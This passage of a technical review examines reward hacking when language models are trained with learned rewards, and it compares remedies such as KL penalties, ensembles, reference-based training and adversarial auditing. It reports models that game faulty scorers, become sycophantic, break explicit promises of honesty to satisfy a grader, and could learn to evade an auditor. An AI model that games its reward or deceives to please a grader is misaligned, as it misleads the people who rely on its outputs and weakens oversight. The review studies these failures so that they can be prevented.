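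Choshen and colleagues also criticised minimum risk training. In their simulations it produced only a little peakiness, because it compares the sampled outputs with one another, but it was also poor at promoting a correct token from third place or below. They proved that the method does not always maximise the expected reward. In their worked example, the best value of the single parameter is 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295. This lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.5605.

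### The effect of a new domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied that the model had little left to learn from the reward, because Choshen and colleagues had applied reinforcement learning to the same kind of data the model had already been trained on. Kiegeland and Kreutzer compared that setup with one in which a model trained on a different collection of texts had to adapt to TED talks. The last column of the table below gives the relative increase in the average probability of the most likely token.

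| Training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain | Rise in top probability, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward, average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| The same, slightly less varied sampling | 34.51 | 24.86 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |

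In the new domain, the constant reward made the model peakier than any other training in the table but left its BLEU score exactly equal to the starting model's, presumably because no later version did better. With a lower learning rate, the constant reward raised BLEU by 0.09 points. Informative rewards raised it by up to 4.5 points with policy-gradient methods and 6.7 with minimum risk training, so peakiness alone cannot explain these improvements. When the domain stayed the same, no method gained much more than half a point and the constant reward barely helped either, so Kiegeland and Kreutzer did not reproduce Choshen and colleagues' gain.

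More varied sampling during training also moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks, but this did not guarantee a better model. In the new domain, considerably more varied sampling reduced the BLEU score after training from 22.62 to 21.58, while less varied sampling raised it to 23.82.

The two studies are compatible if reinforcement learning makes a model peakier under almost any reward, and the reward matters when the model has something to learn from it. This is a mixed result for reward hacking, because errors in the reward can affect training only when the reward itself does. Kiegeland and Kreutzer showed that a good reward can improve a model substantially, and a faulty one can presumably change it just as much.

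### How training finds exploits

In Choshen and colleagues' simulations, REINFORCE could hardly promote a correct token from fifth place, so it is still not obvious how policies learned to write things that the starting model seldom wrote.

Many exploits were already fairly common before training. GPT-2 copied 4% of its summary sentences from Reddit posts before training on human preferences and 71% afterwards. LLaMAX3 wrote 7.67% of its translations in the wrong language before it was trained with MetricX as the reward. At these rates, every large batch contains examples of the exploit, so training can start reinforcing it immediately.

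An exploit also has far more chances to occur than a correct but unlikely word. Suppose an ellipsis has a probability of 0.1% at every position, and each pass through the training data covers 5,000 sentences of 25 tokens. The policy will generate about 125 ellipses per pass. If the scorer rewards them almost everywhere, most of the resulting updates will push the model's shared parameters in the same direction. A correct word with the same probability might fit only one position in one sentence, where the policy would generate it about once in 1,000 passes.

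Choshen and colleagues simulated a single isolated choice, so their simulation left out this effect. They noted that in a real model, an update made in one context can influence others. REINFORCE is slow to learn the right word for a particular sentence, but it can much more quickly learn a habit that is rewarded in thousands of sentences, whether the habit is good or bad.

This may help explain why Pang and colleagues' policies overused ellipses in one run, "conduct" in another and "in accordance with" in a third. Whichever overrated expression gained an early lead would have been sampled and reinforced more. But the researchers also retrained the classifier, so differences between classifiers could explain the variety equally well.

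Each update also changes what the policy samples next, so many small updates can lead it to text that the starting model would never have written, provided that the reward keeps rising along the way. Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily trained summariser reached a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model, which means that its summaries were typically about $10^{108}$ times as probable under it as under the starting model. Nobody could have found its phrase "stubbornly postponees" by sampling from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling would need about $10^{109}$ samples to reach the same divergence.

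*Select and Improve* (2026), a study of reasoning models, lists falling entropy and dependence on the pre-trained model among the recurring findings about reinforcement learning. In its experiments, selecting among strategies present in the pretraining data could contribute more to performance than improving them. Reward hacking can work by the same kind of selection, with the scorer's errors determining which strategy is reinforced.

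### Other ways of using a faulty score

Methods other than REINFORCE can also turn a scorer's errors into bad text. Pang and colleagues are right to treat the choice of algorithm as separate from the scorer's errors, because no algorithm changes which texts BLEURT overrates. However, the algorithm does affect how much overrated text the policy writes.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, exposed flaws in COMET without any reinforcement learning. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a program samples a set $S$ of translations from a model and treats each one in turn as the reference for the others. It outputs the translation with the best average score under the metric $M$:

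$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in S}\; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y' \in S} M(y, y')$$

Selecting outputs with a metric doesn't change the model's parameters, so any errors the selection makes more common must come from how the metric scores outputs. Pombal and colleagues distorted COMET scores just by using the metric to choose among 20 finished translations.

However, selecting outputs only once limits how often an error can appear. If a model writes some kind of bad text 0.1% of the time, picking the best of 20 samples returns it at most 2% of the time, however highly the metric scores it. Training removes this limit because the selected outputs change what the model writes next. By the same calculation as for He and colleagues' best-of-eight method, an error that always gets the highest score would grow from 0.1% of outputs to 98% in four rounds.

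That method uses no policy gradient. Repeatedly training a model on its own highest-scoring outputs is enough to magnify a consistent error in the scorer. REINFORCE may even magnify the error more slowly at first, because its expected update towards a rare behaviour is so small.

Some versions of reinforcement learning magnify small errors further. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven outputs score 0.80 and an eighth scores 0.81, the eighth gets a weight of about 2.6. It would get the same weight if it scored 0.90 or 1.00. An overrated phrase that adds 0.01 to the reward can therefore produce as large an update as one that adds 0.20 when the other outputs in the group have equal rewards.

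Supervised training on a fixed collection of text behaves quite differently. If token $i$ follows a given context in a fraction $q_i$ of the training texts, the expected push on its logit under maximum-likelihood training is

$$q_i - p_i$$

In supervised training, the push on a token shrinks to zero when the model writes it as often as it appears in the data. In the noisy Sudoku experiment, 0.1% of the grids labelled "valid" ended in 7, so supervised training did not push the model to write such grids more often than that. The REINFORCE push $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$ stays positive as long as the token's reward is above average, so an advantage of 0.01 is enough to make the token dominate eventually. A supervised model thus copies errors roughly in proportion to their frequency, while a policy trained on a reward can keep making them more frequent. A KL penalty stops this increase at a point that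 depends on the size of the error and the weight of the penalty.

Supervised training loses this advantage when the training texts are model outputs selected using a faulty score. OpenAI suspected something like this when it found creature words in the supervised data for GPT-5.5.

Offline training, which uses a fixed set of recorded outputs and their scores, comes in between. The policy cannot add new samples of an exploit to the data, which breaks the usual feedback loop. Pang and colleagues suggest learning from demonstrations for this reason. But an offline method can still misestimate the value of text that is rare in the recordings. Jaques and colleagues trained their chatbots entirely on recorded conversations, and the version trained on the reward without a KL penalty still asked a question every turn. Methods that train directly on recorded human preferences can also overoptimise,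 with quality rising and then falling as training continues.

The evidence therefore does not show that REINFORCE is uniquely prone to reward hacking. The clearest difference is between methods that repeatedly train a model on its own new outputs, as ranked by the faulty scorer, and methods that do not. The Sudoku comparison tests this difference most clearly, but it used tiny networks and a fault designed to be easy to exploit. Comparing several algorithms with the same reward, starting model and KL divergence would better isolate the algorithm's effect.

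### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Training can also spread a feature that the reward does not favour. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this trait hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s(x,y)$ measure how much of some trait an output has, and let $\omega(x,y)$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

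$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

with the averages taken before the update, when $\omega$ averages 1. (For traits inside the network, such as patterns of activation, the equation has another term, because the trait of a given output can itself change.) A trait becomes more common if the outputs that have it gain probability, for whatever reason.

An invented example shows how this could apply to goblins. Suppose that a reward favours witty answers and ignores goblins, but that 10% of witty answers and 1% of plain ones mention a goblin. If training raises the share of witty answers from 20% to 80%, the rate of goblin mentions rises from 2.8% to 8.2%. The probability of each witty answer has quadrupled and that of each plain answer has fallen to a quarter, so the covariance is

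$$(0.2 \times 4 \times 0.10) + (0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.01) - 0.028 = 0.054$$

which is the whole increase.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation with a half-billion-parameter language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. In different runs, the suggestion was correct between 10% and 90% of the time. They trained each model with GRPO for 100 updates, each using 16 questions and eight answers per question. They measured sycophancy on 512 other questions by comparing how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it and when the prompt suggested a different wrong answer.

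When the suggestions in training were correct at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion, even though the reward contained no errors. Copying the suggestion earned the reward at least half the time, so a small model that could not solve half of the sums would do better by copying. Copying also works the same way on every question, whereas each sum requires a new calculation. The Price equation closely matched the measured rise in sycophancy.

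That match is weaker evidence of predictive power than it seems, because the equation is an identity and calculating $\omega$ requires the model from both before and after the update. Developers can use the equation to trace when a trait spread, but not to predict before training which traits will spread.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduced trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training lets a general strategy of seeking reward dominate even if it is very improbable at the start. A trick that works in one environment receives updates only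 there, while a general strategy can receive them everywhere, just as the use of ellipses can receive updates in every sentence.

### Models that aim at the grader

The most general strategy would be to work out what the grader (the system that scores outputs) rewards and produce it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward without any notion of the grader, as with BLEURT's hotel review, and a reward-seeking model may write excellent text if its grader is accurate.

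In ordinary use, a model that acts to please the grader may look like one that follows its developers' intentions. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by training copies of it on invented documents with opposite claims, for example that the grader valued completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, or the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

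They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The figures show how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time without any invented documents, so the documents did not cause its dishonesty. Documents linking honesty to reward nearly eliminated that dishonesty.

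In simpler tests, the disagreement was about programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the o3 versions sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the corresponding preference changed little, so it is less likely that later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents.

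Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

With text rewards, a model that reasons about its scorer could be harder to correct than the policies in the earlier cases. Those policies had to write an overrated phrase by chance before training could reinforce it, whereas this model might predict what the scorer overrates. But these experiments covered coding and honesty, not translation or summarisation.

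It is also unclear how widely the result applies. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo 3's training differed from o3's, so it does not refute the original finding, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not make every model reward-seeking.

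## Remedies and the evidence for them

Reward hacking needs both a reward that overrates some kind of text and training that leads the policy to write more of it. Some remedies therefore constrain the policy, and others correct the reward.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The most common restraint is the KL penalty, which ties the policy to the starting model $p_0$. A short derivation gives the policy that training would reach if it maximised the penalised reward completely. For each input $x$, define a new distribution over outputs:

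$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. In the penalised objective, the terms in $p_0$ then cancel:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*\right)$$

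$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $p^*$. It is obtained by multiplying each output's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaling the results to sum to one.

Suppose that a share $s_0$ of the starting model's outputs have some fault, and that these outputs earn $\Delta$ more reward than the rest, which all score the same. Under the best policy, the share becomes

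$$s = \frac{s_0\, e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1 - s_0 + s_0\, e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

The table gives the result for $\Delta = 0.5$.

| $\beta$ | $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ | Final share, starting from 0.1% | Final share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 13% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 96% | 99.6% |

Halving the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 is enough to turn an occasional fault into a nearly universal one. But a penalty strong enough to hold the fault at 0.3% would also hold an equally rare improvement at 0.3% if it earned the same extra reward.

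The right value of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Pang and colleagues used 0.1 when they rewarded translations token by token, and note that a well-known 2022 project on chat assistants used 0.001. Their larger value still gave weak protection, because each extra ellipsis added nearly 1 to the reward. The best policy would therefore multiply the probability of a translation with one more ellipsis, relative to the same translation without it, by about $e^{10}$, or 22,000.

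Raising $\beta$ further brings the policy back to the starting model, including its faults, which may be why Pang and colleagues still saw repetition with a large $\beta$. They also note that the penalty cannot enforce conditions on the outputs as a whole. For example, a developer could not use it to specify that at most one answer in 1,000 may mention a goblin.

### Evidence on KL penalties and early stopping

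Gao and colleagues concluded that a penalty works much like early stopping. They trained policies with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, varying only the penalty weight, and scored the outputs with their gold model. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same whatever the weight. The proxy reward was higher with a penalty, so the penalty widened the gap between the proxy reward and the gold score.

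Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on each update, which indirectly slows the policy's drift, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they do not know why.

Jaques and colleagues' results look more favourable to the penalty, since people gave their chatbots clearly better ratings when training included one. Their experiment compared a policy that stayed close to ordinary language with one that did not, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal distances. Both results would follow if the penalty helps only by keeping the policy close. A penalty can also be too strong. Roit and colleagues' summariser was more faithful with the weaker of two penalties.

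How far a policy should move from its starting point depends partly on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL divergence that grows in proportion to $\ln(pM)$, where $pM$ is the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. A smaller divergence leaves possible gains unused, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. Going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million would only double the recommended divergence. The rule gives only a rate of growth. Developers cannot apply a single value to every method, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain.

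Early stopping requires a measure of quality other than the reward. Li and colleagues had such a measure, ratings from GPT-4o, when they trained their subtitle translator on a fixed reward model. By these ratings, the gap between the policy's translations and the better translations used as a standard first narrowed and then widened, while the reward model's scores rose steadily. Stopping when the gap was narrowest would have kept the early gains. Choosing $\beta$ also requires a separate measure, because a developer who picks the value with the highest proxy reward will tend to pick a weak penalty. Pang and colleagues therefore advise using a separate evaluator, though they admit this is difficult in practice.

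### Imitation and discriminators

Continuing supervised training during reinforcement learning keeps the policy close to human-written text rather than to the starting model. In summarisation, it produced readable summaries where training on ROUGE-L alone had not. In translation, it stopped a model trained on BLEURT from producing the same hotel review for different source sentences.

Pang and colleagues raise two objections to returning to supervised training. First, human-written outputs may be scarce, as they were for summaries of what several news articles agree on. In such tasks, checking an output is often easier than writing one, and a policy that explores could find good outputs that no reference contains. Second, even with plenty of references, supervised training can cause problems of its own, such as translations that are much too short.

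A discriminator requires less data because it learns to distinguish the policy's outputs from any collection of human-written ones, without a reference for each input. Training alternates between rewarding the policy for its main task and rewarding it for outputs that the discriminator classifies as human-written. A discriminator would easily identify a two-token summary as machine-written, since people do not write summaries that short.

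The evidence for discriminators is thin. In a single comparison, from the 2021 work on news articles, the summaries became too poor to report without a discriminator. Pang and colleagues expect a discriminator to remove only low-quality text that is easy to recognise. Discriminators are also hard to train, and text generators rewarded mainly by a discriminator's score have often done worse than supervised ones.

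### Learning only from references

The strictest restraint is to never reward the policy for its own outputs. *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) introduced GOLD, which instead applies a policy gradient to human-written references, so a flaw in the reward cannot favour text that no human wrote.

An ordinary policy gradient averages over the policy's own samples. To estimate that average from other people's text, one multiplies each example by its probability under the policy and divides by its probability under the process that produced it. Pang and He treat every reference as equally likely to have been written, so the divisor is a constant that they can ignore. They also apply the weight to one token at a time instead of multiplying the probabilities of a whole text, which makes the estimate biased but much steadier. With $y$ as the reference, the gradient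 for one example is approximately

$$\sum_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\; Q_t\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

In the most successful version, the reward for a token is its probability under the supervised model, and $Q_t$ is the sum of the rewards for that token and the next few.

If the model gives one reference word a probability of 0.8 and another a probability of 0.01, supervised training pushes up their logits by 0.20 and 0.99, so the less likely word gets the larger push. GOLD multiplies these pushes by the words' probabilities, which gives 0.16 and 0.01 before the factor $Q_t$. Training therefore concentrates on words that the model already rates as likely, and the others have almost no effect. Pang and He tried minimum weights of up to 0.2 so that unlikely words would not always disappear from training.

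GOLD was compared with supervised training on four tasks, including writing a question that a marked phrase in a passage would answer. Crowdworkers compared outputs for 200 examples in each of three tasks.

| Task and score | Supervised | GOLD | Preferred GOLD | Preferred supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing questions, BLEU | 20.68 | 21.98 | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries, ROUGE-2 | 21.28 | 22.09 | 37.5% | 24.5% |
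| XSum summaries, ROUGE-2 | 22.08 | 22.58 | 35.0% | 21.5% |
| German–English translation, BLEU | 34.64 | 35.45 | – | – |

GOLD's lead in the two summarisation tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead in question generation is less certain. However, the crowdworkers chose the summary closer in meaning to the reference without seeing the article. XSum's references often contain details that the article does not support, so these choices do not show that GOLD's summaries were more accurate.

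GOLD also did better than reinforcement learning that used a word-overlap score as the reward. In a test with older networks, question-writing models scored 14.23 BLEU after supervised training, 14.55 when then trained by policy gradient with BLEU as the reward, and 16.10 with GOLD. For CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the policy gradient raised ROUGE-2 by 0.25 points and GOLD raised it by 0.71. But Pasunuru and Bansal's combined rewards had already raised it by 0.67 over a different supervised model, so GOLD had little advantage over reinforcement learning with a better reward.

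The same reward would be unsafe in ordinary reinforcement learning. Pang and He note that searching for the output with the highest probability under a supervised translation model can produce empty translations. GOLD avoids this because it never assigns a reward to an empty output. Pang and He did not test GOLD with a learned metric such as BLEURT, so this protection is inferred from its design and has not been tested directly.

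The drawback of GOLD is a narrower range of outputs. For the older question-writing model, perplexity on human-written questions rose from 29 to 158, because after GOLD training the model assigned low probability to many of the less predictable ones. Pang and He consider this acceptable in translation and summarisation, where one good output is usually enough. They warn that in open-ended conversation the model might settle on one common reply. GOLD also cannot learn from good outputs that are missing from its references.

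### Fresh labels and retrained reward models

The most direct way to repair a reward is to retrain the reward model on people's judgements of the policy's latest outputs. If the policy has begun to exploit a fault, the new data will contain many examples of it. In the Sudoku experiment with mislabelled grids, checking a hundred of the policy's own grids would have exposed the problem.

New labels can also help more than further training on old ones. Gao and colleagues found that making four passes through the same comparisons instead of one left the policy's gold score unchanged, while one pass through four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

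Pang and colleagues consider repeated labelling effective as long as developers can collect enough careful judgements. Translation needs bilingual annotators, sometimes professionals, which limits how often a team can collect new judgements. New labels cannot correct a preference the annotators really have, so Ziegler and colleagues' summariser learned to copy even though the team repeatedly retrained its reward model. Pang and colleagues also cite evidence that training on human feedback can amplify one-sided political views when the annotators are unrepresentative.

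Li and colleagues' method, RIVAL, replaces the annotators with GPT-4o, a stronger translation model. In each round, the reward model learns to score GPT-4o's translations above the policy's current translations and some of its earlier ones. The policy then trains on the updated reward. GPT-4o also rated the resulting Chinese–English subtitles.

| Model | GPT-4o's rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
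| Before training | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Supervised training | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.53 | 66.49 |
| GPT-4o's own translations | 4.00 | 66.82 |

Retraining the reward model once was enough to make the policy better than the supervised model instead of worse. The third round lost part of this gain, although CometKiwi scores kept rising. Li and colleagues suggest that there are so many possible translations that comparisons alone could not keep the policy improving. GPT-4o may also give higher ratings to translations that resemble its own.

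Li and colleagues addressed this instability by having the reward model predict BLEU as well. They reported the effect on a different dataset, from WMT. For English–Chinese, BLEU fell from 33.34 after the first round to 30.14 after the third without the BLEU prediction, and rose from 34.76 to 39.39 with it. Ordinary supervised training reached 38.77, only slightly less. They did not report subtitle ratings with this addition, so it remains unclear whether it would have prevented their fall in the third round.

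RIVAL also takes a lot of compute, since each round retrains a 72-billion-parameter reward model to improve a 7-billion-parameter policy. It also slightly worsened translation between languages outside the training data. English–German BLEU fell from 27.23 to 25.25 after three rounds, though supervised training lowered it further, to 22.16.

Repeated retraining may also fail less visibly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and its scorer can develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. If the policy learns to produce a fault and the scorer learns to reward it, another round of retraining will not remove it.

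### Several reward models at once

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on summarisation and on replies from a chat assistant. They trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models for each task and model size.

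The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with separate pretraining each scored the same 16 outputs, they gave the top score to different outputs more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the differences between the models' scores, especially with a weak KL penalty, because the policy adapted to the particular model that supplied its reward.

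The method of combining the scores can change which answer ranks higher. If five reward models all give a sound answer 0.6, while two of them give an off-topic answer 2.0 and the other three give it −0.1, the off-topic answer has the higher mean (0.74) but the lower minimum (−0.1).

| Combined score | Sound answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Median | 0.60 | −0.10 |
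| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.60 | −0.29 |

Taking the mean selects the off-topic answer, but the two more cautious rules do not. These rules make sense only if the models' scores share a zero point, which ordinary preference training does not provide. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss that keeps the scores for each pair of answers centred near zero.

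Ensembles worked better than single reward models, and those with separately pretrained members worked best. They also gave better results at a given KL divergence, so they can provide a benefit that a KL penalty alone does not. But no way of combining scores helps when every member scores the same thing too highly. Even with ensembles, summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote too little, those trained for general quality wrote too much, and the assistant overused stock formats.

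Pretraining several models from scratch is too expensive for most developers. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs. In some, the ensemble members share one network and differ only in their final layers or in small sets of added parameters. In another, developers average the parameters of several reward models into one. All of these designs start from shared pretraining, which in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments left ensemble members with more similar errors than separate pretraining did.

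### Fixed checks and edited reward models

When developers know what a policy is exploiting, they can fix it directly. In translation, WALAR added tests for output language and word alignment, and OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words. Such fixes take little work, but they cover only known faults and can fail even for those. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence in preference training, but did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

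Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tried editing the reward model itself. Most reward models turn a text into a list of numbers $h$ and multiply it by a fixed list of weights $w$ to get the score $w \cdot h$. Liu and colleagues collected pairs of answers in which one was sound and the other had a deliberate flaw, such as missing caveats or an invented authority. For pairs where the reward model preferred the flawed answer, they averaged the difference between the two lists. This gives a direction for each type of flaw. If $P$ is the projection onto all these directions together, the edited weights are

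$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

A two-dimensional example illustrates the edit. Let $w = (1, 0.8)$, and let a sound answer have $h = (3, 1)$ and a flawed one $h = (2, 3)$. Before the edit, the sound answer scores 3.8 and the flawed one scores higher, at 4.4. The direction from the sound answer to the flawed one is $(-1, 2)$, and the projection of $w$ onto it is $(-0.12, 0.24)$.

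| $\alpha$ | Edited weights | Sound answer | Flawed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.8) | 3.80 | 4.40 |
| 1 | (1.12, 0.56) | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| 1.25 | (1.15, 0.50) | 3.95 | 3.80 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit stops the flaw from affecting the score. A larger value penalises the flaw, and Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5 for all eight reward models they tested.

Their benchmark contains 1,203 pairs covering 13 types of flaw, many of them in legal answers that attorneys had written or revised. The unedited reward models scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of test pairs, but some did far worse on particular flaws. When the flawed answer had lost its caveats, one model scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time. According to the paper's text, editing raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 more than the better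 of two retraining attempts. The detailed results give larger averages of 24.0 and 16.6 points.

The paper also states that accuracy on the other flaws improved for all eight models, but its results show small falls for three of them. The largest was 1.9 points.

The method needs no retraining and adds no computation to scoring, but it requires examples of each flaw and access to the reward model's weights. Its main weakness is that Liu and colleagues never trained a policy on an edited reward model. A policy trained on a reward edited to penalise missing caveats might add too many.

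### A comparison of remedies

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared several remedies on the same models. Their own method, ARA, first looks for faults in a fixed reward model. A policy called the Hacker learns to raise the model's score, while a small network called the Auditor learns to recognise the Hacker's exploits. The Hacker also earns reward for escaping detection, so both improve.

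The Auditor reads the reward model's internal numbers, not just its final score. Genuine and exploitative answers can have the same score and still differ internally. To decide which of the Hacker's answers to treat as exploits, Beigi and colleagues calculate

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

where $G$ measures how far the answer's reward exceeds that of the answer people preferred. $C$ measures whether the answer differs from the rejected one in the same internal direction as the preferred answer does. An answer with $G = 1$ gets a suspicion score of 0.9 if $C = 0.1$, but only 0.1 if $C = 0.9$.

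Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a new policy on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\, A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81% of its reward, and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4%. (This assumes positive rewards. Shrinking a negative reward towards zero would make a suspicious answer more attractive.)

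The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy rate comes from Sharma and colleagues' tests of whether a model abandons correct answers when the user disagrees. Length and ROUGE-L come from a separate experiment on length bias.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Tokens | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 22.8 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 24.1 |
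| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 23.5 |
| Ensemble (mean score) | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 23.6 |
| Separate reward output for length | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 24.3 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 23.8 |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 25.0 |

Every remedy reduced both faults. All except ARA lowered PPO's helpfulness score by at least a tenth, while ARA kept almost all of it. The comparison between ARA and the retrained reward model is the most informative. Both methods used the Hacker's answers, so the remaining difference of 6.7 points in sycophancy probably comes from the Auditor. Results for two other language models were similar.

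The evidence has clear limits. Beigi and colleagues developed the best-performing method and also ran all the methods they compared it with. They report only one KL setting for each model, although the effect of a KL penalty depends heavily on $\beta$. Their ensemble used the mean, which gives the least protection when the members disagree. They used automatic measures, including GPT-4o's judgements, instead of human readers.

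Their training curves also show why one stopping rule would not suit every fault. With length bias, the policy's true performance peaked early and then fell, whereas with sycophancy, reward and performance rose together for a long time before diverging.

An Auditor trained on only one fault, either sycophancy or excessive length, also reduced the other. Training it only on sycophancy cut the average answer length from 347 tokens to 178, and training it only on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. This is useful because developers rarely know in advance which fault a policy will develop.

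ARA requires an extra round of adversarial training, several new settings to tune and full access to the reward model. The Auditor also stays fixed while the final policy trains, so with longer training the policy could learn to get round it, just as Beigi and colleagues argue a policy can eventually get round a retrained reward model. They acknowledge that their method may miss faults that come from the preference data. If people sincerely prefer flattering answers, as ChatGPT's users seemed to in April 2025, flattery lies in the same internal direction as the answers they chose, and the Auditor is unlikely to flag it.
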